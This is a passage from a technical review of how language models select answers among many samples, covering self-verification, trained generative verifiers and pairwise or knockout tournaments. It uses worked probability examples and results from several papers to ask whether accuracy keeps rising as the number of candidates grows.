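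Their explanation may still be right about where the high scores come from. A's top score could indicate a rigorous solution, if 10% of correct responses and 0.1% of wrong ones look rigorous. But the curve would be identical if the top score depended on something else more common in correct responses, such as a familiar method. Researchers could test the explanation by having people rate the rigour of the winning solutions at different values of N. They could also write the same correct argument with more or less care and see how its score changes. The rewriting experiment doesn't settle this, because the model rewrote both correct and wrong responses.

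### Which questions the curves include

The set of ambiguous questions grows with N, and the questions added at larger N tend to be hard, so they probably lower conditional selection accuracy. This makes the rise harder to dismiss, but it also means the curve doesn't cover the same questions at every N.

To reduce noise, Zhao and colleagues also removed every question that a vote among 200 responses answered correctly, and questions on which 50 random responses would almost certainly be all correct or all wrong. The first rule alone leaves few questions, at most 7 on AIME, 35 on MATH, 46 on LiveBench Math and 62 on LiveBench Reasoning. These limits come from subtracting the vote's successes from coverage.

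This leaves out the easier questions, where declines are most likely to show. The outcome-supervised verifier's decline showed there in the experiment with 1,860 solutions per problem.

On MATH, self-verification without comparisons got some of these omitted questions wrong. It solved three fewer questions than the vote, so it must have missed at least three that the vote got right. For each one it solved among the 35 remaining questions, it must have missed another that the vote got right. None of those failures can appear in the implicit-scaling curve for MATH. We don't know whether they became more common as N grew, because the paper reports these results only at N = 200.

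Each curve is an average over 20 random draws from one pool of responses and checks. Averaging smooths the curves but can't show how much they would change with a fresh pool. As in the 1,860-solution experiment, the right-hand end of each curve depends on a few responses per question.

### Poor judgement of single responses

Zhao and colleagues found that models of the time were often bad at verification. They built a benchmark from questions left over from their experiments, pairing a correct response with a wrong one. In one logic puzzle, the wrong response relies on a statement by a character called Luna that the puzzle doesn't contain. The rest of the reasoning looks orderly, so a verifier has to go back to the question to notice that the statement was made up.

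The researchers showed other models one response at a time and asked whether it was correct. GPT-4o recognised only 31.0% of the wrong responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 22.5%, while o1-preview recognised 68.8%. Someone guessing "correct" at random 80% of the time would have rejected 20% of them. These models are old, and because the researchers picked the examples by hand from their search experiments, the figures don't measure how often the models would accept an ordinary wrong response.

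Asking again didn't always help. When the models had to say which of two responses was correct, a vote over five attempts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.2% to 35.4%. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model that reasons before answering, from 80% to 89.1%. Repeated attempts, including fifty checks per response, average out random mistakes, but they make a wrong verdict more likely if the model usually makes the same mistake.

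In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) measured this limit with a model ByteDance had trained specifically to check solutions. They collected 64 solutions to each AIME question and 64 checks of each solution. As they used more checks, the accuracy of the majority verdict levelled off at about 97.5% on the 2024 exam and 96.0% on the 2025 one. They attribute the remaining mistakes to biases that further checks can't remove. On one problem, the verifier misjudged 17 of 64 solutions, even though the generator solved it 67% of the time.

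### Later tests of self-verification

Later papers test parts of the method on other models and tasks, with mixed results. *FineVerify* (2026) comes closest to showing a second rising curve. It applies self-verification to questions that a model answers by searching the web. The model breaks each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against them, using the evidence it found. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16 and hadn't levelled off. Best-of-N with a single overall score per candidate improved at first, then stalled or grew slowly. Detailed checks seem to matter here too, although 16 samples is too few to expose many rare mistakes.

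Newer models may have less to gain from checking themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and more from checking those of another model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from related models. Zhao and colleagues had instead expected self-verification to work better as models learned to reason more soundly.

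The benefit was smallest for models that had learned to reason at length. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work as they write. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Gemini 1.5 Pro also predates the widespread use of such training, so its large gains from checking its answers may not carry over to models trained this way.

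This doesn't contradict the rise with Gemini, because the two papers measure different things. Lu and colleagues used one yes-or-no check per solution and estimated the benefit as

gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. That is the long-run gain from returning the first solution to pass. It treats every accepted solution alike, so it can't show whether the few that pass 49 checks out of 50 are much more reliable than those that pass 30. They also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and all four of the Gemini benchmarks test one or the other.

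Best-of-N can also do badly on AIME. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) tested it on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using a trained verifier that scored solutions without writing out any reasoning. Each of four DeepSeek models generated 128 solutions per question. Best-of-N was slightly less accurate than voting with few samples and much less accurate with many. Its accuracy may still have risen, but more slowly than the vote's, whereas Gemini's lead over the vote grew with more responses. The experiments differ in both generator and verifier, so they don't show whether written reasoning made the difference.

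## Do trained generative verifiers keep gaining as candidates multiply?

Trained generative verifiers gain from extra candidates in the best-known experiments, but several of these experiments stop at 32 candidates or fewer, too few to expose rare mistakes. Some of the reported improvement also comes from checking each candidate more times, which affects errors differently than adding candidates does.

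### How a model learns to write checks

Gemini checked its own answers with nothing but prompts. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models for the job instead. Their verifier, GenRM, reads a problem and a candidate solution, writes out a check of the steps, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token. The model samples its reasoning, so a second check of the same solution can end in a different probability. GenRM therefore averages over M checks:

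score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M,

where p₁ is the probability of "Yes" after the first check, p₂ after the second, and so on. The researchers normally used 32 checks.

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays for three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off if bundled. One candidate solution takes the 20% off $10 instead of $20, so it says Tim saves $42 instead of the correct $34. A scoring verifier (one that outputs a score without writing anything) gave this solution 0.999. GenRM computed the bundle's cost as $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

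The researchers trained GenRM on written checks that ended in the right verdict. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks. While it wrote each check, the researchers showed it another solution that reached the right answer, which GenRM itself never saw. Without this extra solution, many of the checks with correct verdicts would have contained poor reasoning, because a guess is right half the time. Showing Gemini the extra solution raised best-of-16 accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter verifier from 87.8% to 91.7%.

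GenRM's advantage comes mainly from the written reasoning. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also trained a version that immediately answers "Yes" or "No", and it was about as good as a scoring verifier or slightly better. Training also mattered. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write checks without special training, selected less accurately than trained verifiers from the smaller Gemma family, even with the same number of checks.

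### More candidates or more checks

Papers on generative verifiers often report gains from "test-time compute", which can mean more candidates (N) or more checks of each one (M). The two are easy to confuse, and *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the letter N for both. Writing N candidates and checking each one M times takes N(1 + M) pieces of reasoning, so 32 candidates with 32 checks each take 1,056.

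To see what extra checks can fix, suppose that check number i gives a candidate the score

s + b + eᵢ,

where s is the score the candidate deserves. The error b is the same in every check of that candidate, perhaps because the verifier never notices a certain kind of mistake. The error eᵢ is random and differs from check to check. If the random errors are independent with variance σ², their average over M checks has variance σ²/M. With σ = 0.4, the typical random error is 0.4 for one check, 0.2 for four and 0.07 for 32. But a shared error of 0.3 is still 0.3 after any number of checks.

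One of GenRM's published examples shows a large random error. A candidate solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13, and GenRM gave it an average score of 0.438 over 32 checks. If each check ended in a nearly certain yes or no, about 14 of the 32 accepted the solution, so a single check would have been close to a coin toss. Averaging 32 checks leaves this solution almost no chance of getting a top score by luck, but a mistake that all 32 checks miss still gets a top score every time.

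An invented question shows how the two numbers interact. The generator answers it correctly 10% of the time, and a correct solution passes each check with probability 90%. Ordinary wrong solutions pass 20% of the time. One sample in 1,000, however, contains a mistake that the verifier hardly ever notices, and passes 99% of the time. A candidate's score is the share of checks it passes, and the system breaks ties at random. Best-of-N then has the following accuracy:

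| Checks per candidate | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| 32 | 65% | 93% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 65% | 90% | 37% |
| Coverage | 65% | 100% | 100% |

With one check, more than a quarter of all candidates pass and the system has no way to rank those that do, so extra candidates barely help. Four checks remove most of the random error, because an ordinary wrong solution passes all four only 0.16% of the time.

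Beyond that point, more checks lower accuracy when N is large. With four checks and 1,000 candidates, the rare convincing wrong answer usually ties with dozens of correct solutions, so it is seldom selected. With unlimited checks, each candidate's score settles at its true pass rate, which is 99% for the convincing wrong answer and 90% for every correct solution. The wrong answer is then selected whenever it appears, which happens in 63% of samples of 1,000.

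In practice, correct solutions vary, and some may pass even more reliably than the best wrong ones. GenRM also averages probabilities instead of counting votes, which makes exact ties less common. But the example shows why a gain from more checks doesn't guarantee a gain from more candidates. Extra checks make the ranking more precise, which helps at large N only if the solutions the verifier approves most consistently are correct.

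### GenRM's results with up to 32 candidates

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues tested GenRM on GSM8K and MATH-500 with solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and on two kinds of word puzzle with solutions from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They gave every verifier the same solutions to choose from.

| Problems | Largest N | One sample | Best-of-N with GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 32 | 5.0% | 45.3% |
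| GSM8K | 16 | 73.0% | 93.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32 | 28.0% | 44.6% |

The MATH-500 result is impressive because the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. GenRM also needed just five candidates there to match the scoring verifier's accuracy at N = 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. GenRM was well ahead of the scoring verifier at N = 32, so its own accuracy must have risen between five candidates and 32. On GSM8K, the reduction was only 1.2-fold.

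On the word puzzles, GenRM came close to coverage. One puzzle asks for the last letters of a list of names, and the other for a list of words in alphabetical order. Checking a solution involves mechanical questions, such as whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob". A program wrote the training checks, so they contained no mistakes for the verifier to learn. The verifier was tested on longer lists than it had trained on, but on tasks this simple, few errors are likely to recur in every check. Mathematics is probably harder to verify.

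The researchers also varied the number of checks on GSM8K while keeping N at 16. Accuracy improved with more checks for verifiers of all three sizes, and averaging just two checks beat a single check written by choosing the most likely token at each point. Random error was therefore still causing these verifiers to miss correct answers. The experiment did not test the effect of adding more candidates.

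The GSM8K test also uses too few candidates to show that GenRM avoids the decline Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021. Their outcome-supervised verifier kept improving on the same benchmark until 400 samples, so a test that stopped at 16, as GenRM's did, would have missed the decline. The tests with 32 candidates have the same limitation.

### ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a generative verifier to judge each step of a solution. They started with models that had already learned to reason at length and trained them on 1,000 written checks. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the checks for solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept only the checks that agreed with the human label on every step. This used about 8,000 labels, roughly 1% of the dataset.

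Even this small amount of training made a large difference. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model often got stuck in loops or began solving the problem instead of checking the solution. On two difficult sets of solutions, 13% and 19% of its checks gave no usable verdict. Training reduced both figures to about 2%. On the first set, the model's F1 score, which combines success on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 72.8 to 87.3.

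The verifier, ThinkPRM, then chose among up to 32 candidates. The paper calls this best-of-N, but it used weighted voting on every benchmark except AIME 2024, where ranking by score alone worked better for all the verifiers. AIME 2024 is therefore the only benchmark here that tests selection by highest score alone. ThinkPRM had the best curve of the methods compared there, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

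A test on 86 physics questions from GPQA showed a clearer contrast between ThinkPRM and a scoring verifier trained on all of PRM800K. At 32 candidates, the scoring verifier's accuracy dropped substantially, and ThinkPRM finished 8 points ahead, or about seven questions. Both verifiers had trained only on mathematics, so written reasoning may transfer better to a new subject. The drop also shows that weighted voting doesn't always prevent a decline.

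On 100 problems from MATH-500, averaging four checks worked better than using one, but eight worked about as well as four. Doubling the checks should have helped if random error were still the main problem, so the plateau suggests that most of the remaining mistakes were shared between checks, though a gain of one or two problems would be hard to detect in a test this small. Shi and Jin saw the same kind of plateau with Heimdall, their trained checker.

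Khalifa and colleagues also note that scores based on the probability of "Yes" tend to cluster near 0 and 1. With many candidates, several may be nearly tied at the top, and averaging more checks separates them only if the checks sometimes disagree.

### GenPRM and the use of code

GenPRM, the verifier from Zhao, Liu and colleagues, also judges one step at a time, but it can write a short Python program to test the step. The system runs the program and returns the output to the verifier before the verifier decides.

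Running code is a promising way to reduce errors shared across checks, though the measured benefit was small. A model may make the same arithmetic mistake in every check, but a Python program will do the arithmetic correctly if the model writes the right program. On ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 79.3 with eight checks that used written reasoning alone and 80.5 with eight that also ran code. A version trained to give its verdict directly scored 60.0, so written reasoning accounts for most of the improvement. Code can't help if the model has misunderstood the problem and tests the wrong calculation.

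The researchers also tried to improve the training labels. Math-Shepherd's labels can count a bad step as good if the model recovers from it, so GenPRM's labels compare the chance of success before and after the step:

progress = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before it).

A step counts as good if this ratio is at least 0.8. For example, a step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% has a ratio of 0.5 and is labelled bad, even though some attempts still succeed. The researchers then discarded every solution where any of these labels differed from another model's judgement. About half remained, leaving 23,000 training examples. The new labels raised the single-check ProcessBench score from 73.2 to 75.2.

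GenPRM chose among as many as 256 candidates on AIME 2024 and the slightly easier AMC 2023. That tests large N much better than 32 candidates would, though it would still miss most of the rarest mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report that GenPRM beat the scoring verifiers and that its lead grew with more candidates and more checks. The growing lead is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that GenPRM's own accuracy kept rising, because a lead can also grow when the other verifiers get worse.

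With a fixed number of tokens on AMC 2023, writing more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better when the budget was small, but using more of the tokens on GenPRM's checks worked better when it was large.

### Does a cheaper verifier do better for the same money?

Generative verifiers use so much compute to write out their checks that a weaker verifier can do better with the same compute by choosing from more candidates. In *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues cite Singhi and colleagues (2025), who found that generative verification needed up to eight times as much compute as majority voting to match it. Even with 128 times as much, it gained only 3.8%.

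*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, a longer paper by the same group, compared Heimdall with a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring verifier. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote up to 128 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Writing 32 solutions took about 24 minutes on one graphics processor. Scoring them all took the smaller verifier 1.7 seconds, while checking all of them twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes.

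Both systems combined the verifier's scores with the number of times each answer appeared. When Heimdall checked every solution twice, the lower-compute system was more accurate at time limits below 22.5 minutes per problem, and Heimdall was more accurate above that. With one check per solution, Heimdall remained less accurate at equal compute for up to 128 candidates.

The largest reported lead for the cheap system was 15.3 points, with a limit of 13.8 minutes. The running times show how many candidates each system could afford:

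| Time per problem | Candidates with Heimdall | Candidates with the scoring verifier | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 minutes | 1 or 2 | about 17 | Scoring verifier, by 15.3 points |
| 15.7 minutes | about 4 | about 20 | Scoring verifier, by 2.8 points |
| 22.5 minutes | about 7 | about 30 | About equal |

(The candidate counts are estimates from the times reported for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates.)

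At the shortest limit, Heimdall had only one or two candidates to choose from, so even a perfect verifier could have helped little. With about four candidates, it was within 3 points of a system that had about 20. Heimdall evidently benefited much more from each candidate, and it lost at the shorter limits because each candidate took about four times as long to write and check.

The comparison is useful for deciding how to use a compute budget, but it gives no reason to think that Heimdall's accuracy stops rising as N grows. With a fixed number of checks, every extra candidate adds compute, so plotting accuracy against compute instead of N stretches or shifts the curve without turning a rise into a fall. Heimdall took the lead at larger budgets, where more candidates no longer added much to the lower-compute system's accuracy.

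We can't read either system's results as a best-of-N curve, however, because selection also depends on how many candidates gave each answer. When the researchers used only the scoring verifier's scores and chose the highest-scoring candidate, accuracy on AIME 2024 soon levelled off and even fell. With 32 candidates on AIME 2025, best-of-N reached 60.8%, majority voting 66.6%, and the best combination of scores and answer counts 69.1%. Montgomery and colleagues found the same ordering on that exam with a 7-billion-parameter scoring verifier, so the larger model didn't remove the need for answer counts.

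The combination that did best on AIME 2025 takes the average score of all solutions with the same final answer and subtracts a penalty if the answer is rare:

value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of candidates that gave the answer. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that 40 of 128 candidates give the same answer, with an average score of 0.7. The penalty is 0.06, which leaves a value of 0.64. A convincing wrong answer that appears once with a score of 0.99 loses 1.21 and ends up at −0.22. To beat the common answer, even an answer with a perfect score would have to appear at least six times.

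This penalty keeps the system from selecting isolated mistakes that score highly, so the system can keep gaining from more candidates with a weak verifier. But the penalty also applies to isolated correct answers. Gemini's correct answer of 601, which appeared only once in 200 responses, would not have been selected under this rule.

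## Does comparing candidates with each other prevent the decline?

Models often choose better when they compare candidates than when they score each one alone, but accuracy can still fall as N grows. This happens with separate scoring if the highest scores go mostly to wrong solutions, and with comparison if some wrong solution usually beats the correct ones. Gemini scored all its candidates first and compared only the closest, whereas the methods below choose by comparison alone.

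### Why two solutions can be easier to judge than one

As with Gemini's comparisons, a disagreement between two solutions shows the judge where to look for a mistake.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics contest, where the task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. Rotations count as different. Two solutions correctly list the forbidden pairs and work out that 7 must sit between 1 and 2. One then fixes 7 in a single position and gets 8 arrangements, while the other allows for all seven positions and gets the correct answer, 56. The first solution reads well by itself, but the missing factor of seven is easy to see when the two are compared. Four of the five verifiers that compared them preferred the correct one, and the fifth, which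 checked only units, found no difference.

Comparison can also separate candidates that a verifier scores equally. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When the same model scored them one at a time, it gave 12 of the 16 the maximum score of 10, and the system picked a program that was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared programs in pairs, it identified the difference in speed and chose a correct one. On another problem, where only one of 16 solutions was correct, the model scored that solution 8 and a wrong one 10, but the correct solution won its pairwise comparisons.

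These examples were chosen to show the method working. Comparison adds little if both solutions contain the same mistake, or if the judge lacks the knowledge to settle the disagreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparison helps most on reasoning problems, where the judge can follow two arguments side by side, and less on questions that depend on a fact the model doesn't know.

Judges also tend to favour a solution because of its position in the prompt. Guan and Du therefore run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and choose the winner at random if the two verdicts conflict.

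### The knockout tournament

Chen and colleagues proved that a fallible judge can bring accuracy as close to 100% as we like, under two assumptions. The generator must have some chance of writing a correct solution, and for every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the judge must pick the correct one more than half the time. The judge can be the same model as the generator.

In the knockout tournament, the generator writes N candidates and the system pairs them off. The judge compares each pair K times, and the candidate that wins the majority of comparisons advances. This repeats until one candidate remains.

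Let p(i) be the probability that a candidate still in the tournament after i rounds is correct, and let c be the judge's accuracy in a match between a correct and an incorrect solution. (If it varies from pair to pair, c is the lowest value.) The two candidates in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so they are independent. Both are correct with probability p(i)², and then the winner is certain to be correct. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(i)(1 − p(i)), and then the correct one wins with probability at least c. Therefore

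p(i+1) ≥ p(i)² + 2c·p(i)(1 − p(i)) = p(i) + (2c − 1)(p(i) − p(i)²).

If c is above 0.5, the last term is positive until p(i) reaches 1, so every round raises accuracy. With c = 0.6 and a starting accuracy of 30%, the first round adds 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042, which brings accuracy to 34.2%. Ten rounds, which take 1,024 candidates, bring it to about 76%. With c = 0.8, six rounds and 64 candidates bring it to about 96%. Once accuracy is high, each doubling of N multiplies the failure rate by roughly 2(1 − c), which is 0.8 when c = 0.6 and 0.4 when c = 0.8.

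Repeating the comparisons raises c. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a given pair, a majority vote over 17 comparisons is right about 80% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to 20%. So the assumption has to hold for every pair, and an average above chance isn't enough.

Chen and colleagues also bound the failure rate when both N and K grow. If a is the judge's accuracy in a single comparison, then

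failure rate ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂N⌉ × exp(−2K(a − 0.5)²),

where p is the generator's accuracy with one sample. The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. For the second, pick any correct candidate and follow its path to the final. Only the matches on this path need to go right, which means six matches with 64 candidates and ten with 1,024. With 64 candidates and p = 0.3, the bound guarantees 99% accuracy if the judge makes 36 comparisons per match at a = 0.8, or 320 at a = 0.6. These are worst-case numbers, and a real tournament would usually need fewer.

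### One persuasive wrong solution

The proof fails if the generator can write even one wrong solution that usually beats correct ones. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time and the judge has c = 0.8 against ordinary wrong solutions. One sample in 1,000, however, is a persuasive wrong solution that wins 90% of its matches against anything else. The last column of this table shows what happens to accuracy:

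| Candidates | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.8, with the persuasive solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| 16 | 48% | 84% | 83% |
| 64 | 58% | 96% | 93% |
| 256 | 68% | 99% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 99.9% | 70% |
| 4,096 | 83% | almost 100% | 34% |

Accuracy rises up to 64 candidates and then collapses, as it can with a scoring verifier. The persuasive solution's share of the surviving candidates follows the same recurrence as a correct solution's, with 0.9 in place of c. While that share is small, it nearly doubles each round, so the tournament amplifies this mistake as it does correct answers.

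A routine test of the judge on random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because only about one pair in 700 contains the persuasive solution. The judge's accuracy on these pairs is 79.9%.

A knockout tournament selects the same candidate as best-of-N if the judge gives each solution a fixed score and always picks the higher one. A tournament can do better only if the judge detects something in a pair that it would miss in either solution alone, or if several comparisons average out its random errors.

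The assumption is sufficient but not necessary for improvement. Verifier A from the earlier example violates it by giving its top score to a few wrong solutions, which beat most of the correct ones. A's best-of-N accuracy still rises to about 98%.

### League tournaments

Chen and colleagues' second method is a league in which each candidate meets several opponents and the system returns the one with the highest average win rate, so a single loss doesn't eliminate a candidate. The theorem requires the generator to have some chance of writing a "strong" correct solution, one whose average win rate against the generator's output exceeds that of every wrong solution by a fixed margin. A strong solution may lose to a particular wrong one if it wins enough other matches, and other correct solutions don't have to be strong.

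In one of their examples, the correct answer, X, makes up 20% of the samples, and two wrong answers, Y and Z, make up 20% and 60%. X loses to Y 60% of the time but beats Z 90% of the time, and Y and Z are evenly matched. The average win rates are 72% for X, 52% for Y and 42% for Z, so a large league returns X. A knockout's accuracy rises from 20% with one candidate to 63% with 64, then falls to 49% with 1,024. It falls because the early rounds remove most copies of Z and leave X to face Y.

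The league isn't always the better choice. In another example from Chen and colleagues, with the same three shares, X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, but Y beats Z 90% of the time. A knockout converges on X. In a league, Y's easy wins against Z raise its average to 72%, ahead of X's 58%, so the wrong answer wins. They acknowledge that the league isn't guaranteed to succeed when a wrong solution has the highest win rate.

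The persuasive solution from the table above is an example. Its average win rate is 90%, against 71% for a correct solution, so a large league selects it whenever it appears, which is in 64% of sets of 1,024. In a knockout it must win ten rounds, so it is selected only about 30% of the time.

When a candidate meets many opponents, its average win rate settles at a fixed value, which serves as a score. A large league is therefore a form of best-of-N, and the condition for separately scored candidates applies to it too. Accuracy keeps rising if candidates with higher win rates are at least as likely to be correct. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes other ways to turn comparisons into one number per candidate, including the Elo ratings used in chess and the Bradley–Terry model, which fits hidden scores whose differences predict which candidate wins. These methods use the same verdicts, so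 they can't correct a judge that consistently prefers a wrong solution.

### Chen and colleagues' experiments

The main experiments used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a mixture in which each model wrote half the candidates and made half the comparisons. The knockout raised the mixture's accuracy from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On GPQA-diamond, a subset of the questions, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. Accuracy also rose for GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues report that the method worked on MATH-500 and on a version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

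Every model except Llama 3.1 did better with a knockout than with a majority vote over the same candidates. A knockout among N candidates with K comparisons per match uses about (K + 1)N model calls, but it still did better than voting when both used the same number of calls. For the mixture, a knockout among 8 candidates, which takes about 40 calls, beat a majority vote over 64 candidates.

Using a mix of models as judges can help satisfy the assumption. Suppose one judge is right 70% of the time on one problem and 50% on another, and the reverse is true for a second judge. Each judge alone fails to meet the assumption on one problem, but taking half the comparisons from each gives 60% accuracy on both.

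To connect their results with the theorem, Chen and colleagues estimated how often the judge picked the correct solution over an incorrect one on each question, giving more weight to later rounds, where the surviving wrong solutions are usually stronger. They then ran new tournaments on only the questions that had an estimate above 50% and a mixture of correct and incorrect candidates. Accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off, and a stricter cut-off brought it closer to 100%. This is a fair test of the theory because the tournaments were run after the questions were chosen. But choosing the questions requires the answer key, so a user couldn't use this method to find out when to trust a tournament.

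The theory gives no guarantee on the remaining questions. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on every pair, the recurrence lowers accuracy from 30% with one candidate to 11% with 64. The rising benchmark average could hide declines like this.

The league gave similar results. The mixture's accuracy rose from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates, and comparing each candidate with four or five others worked about as well as comparing it with all 15.

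Repeating each comparison more times made little difference once the judge had compared the candidates in both orders and, for the mixture, both models had judged them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge's low sampling temperature, which makes its verdicts vary little.

Each tournament was run only once per model and benchmark. A bracket of 64 contains 32 separate tournaments of two and 16 of four, so the averages for small N are good, but the result for N = 64 depends on a single tournament per question.

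### Reading many candidates at once

A judge can compare more than two candidates at once. In *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model reads up to 16 solutions together, groups them by final answer, looks for contradictions and names the best one. With 64 candidates, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, then chooses among the four winners. This takes five comparisons, while a knockout in pairs would need 63 over six rounds.

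They tested this on 256 problems from recent AIME exams and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B. Except for the 72-billion-parameter reward model, which scored solutions without writing anything, QwQ-32B was also the judge:

| Method | Accuracy | Conditional selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 66.8% | 78% |
| Majority voting | 68.4% | 80% |
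| QwQ-32B scores each solution separately | 69.1% | 81% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% | 85% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4% | 86% |
| Coverage | 85.2% | 100% |

(The last column is accuracy divided by coverage.)

One run of GenSelect solved about eight more of the 256 problems than separate scoring by the same model. This is a fair test of comparison at a fixed N, though the difference is modest. Group size hardly affected accuracy, which was between 72.1% and 72.6% with one run whether the judge read 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time. Reading more solutions together therefore saved compute without improving the choice.

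Toshniwal and colleagues also compared GenSelect with voting at roughly equal compute. One system generated N solutions and ran GenSelect N times, while the other generated 2N solutions and took a vote:

| N | DeepSeek-R1: GenSelect | DeepSeek-R1: vote over 2N | QwQ-32B: GenSelect | QwQ-32B: vote over 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.4% | 82.8% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
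| 16 | 87.1% | 84.4% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

GenSelect improves with more candidates for both models, but the number of selection runs also grows, and either increase could explain the improvement. In a separate test with 64 candidates and 32 runs, DeepSeek-R1 again reached 87.1% and QwQ-32B reached 73.0%. These results show no sign of a decline up to 64 candidates, although DeepSeek-R1 appears to have stopped improving by 16.

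### Pairs against separate scores

To isolate the effect of comparison, Singh and colleagues had a model rate its own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs.

The pairwise method counts decisive wins more heavily. If a judge gives two solutions ratings r₁ and r₂, the comparison has weight |r₁ − r₂|/9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. A result of 9 to 3 therefore has six times the weight of 6 to 5. The system first compares every solution a few times, then uses its remaining comparisons on pairs with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, this gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for randomly chosen pairs.

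| Benchmark | Model | N | Separate scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 165 programming problems | GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16 | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, 300 software bugs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 28.3% | 33.3% |

The gains are 12 and 11 problems on CodeContests and 15 bugs on SWE-bench Lite. On HMMT problems, the pairwise method also gained 10 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 points with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

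The pairwise method can use up to three comparisons per candidate, so part of its advantage could come from extra checking. But when both methods were limited to 64 model calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct still averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with pairwise comparisons and 33% with separate scores. The pairwise system generated 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons, while the other generated 32 solutions and scored each once. This is good evidence that comparisons are a better use of the calls, but it can't show how either method behaves as N grows, because the pairwise system never had more than 16 candidates.

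Guan and Du reached a similar conclusion with eight candidates. They used several verifiers, each checking one aspect of a solution, such as its logic. In one condition the verifiers voted between pairs of solutions in a knockout tournament, and in the other they approved or rejected each solution separately. The knockout beat separate approval, majority voting and a reward model in 14 of the 15 combinations of five task sets and three generators. Part of its lead over separate approval may arise because yes-or-no verdicts leave many candidates tied.

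### Training models to compare

None of the judges so far was trained specifically for the task. In *Pairwise RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained one on 443,000 written comparisons of solutions to mathematics problems. It reads two solutions, reasons about both and marks each as correct or incorrect. The tournament pairs only candidates with different final answers. If the judge marks both correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both incorrect, both are eliminated. Liu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 40% to 60% over conventional reward models on the harder half of MATH-500, and better results than a generative verifier that judged solutions one at a time with the same compute.

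The training data has a weakness that matters for large N. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 2.2 million comparisons while running tournaments among 24 solutions per problem, and the researchers kept only the roughly 1.3 million in which it had judged both solutions correctly. This keeps false verdicts out of the data but also discards the comparisons in which Gemini accepted a wrong solution. Lightman and colleagues instead sent their verifier's worst mistakes to human labellers. The filtered data may teach a model to compare well in general without teaching it to resist the most persuasive wrong solutions.

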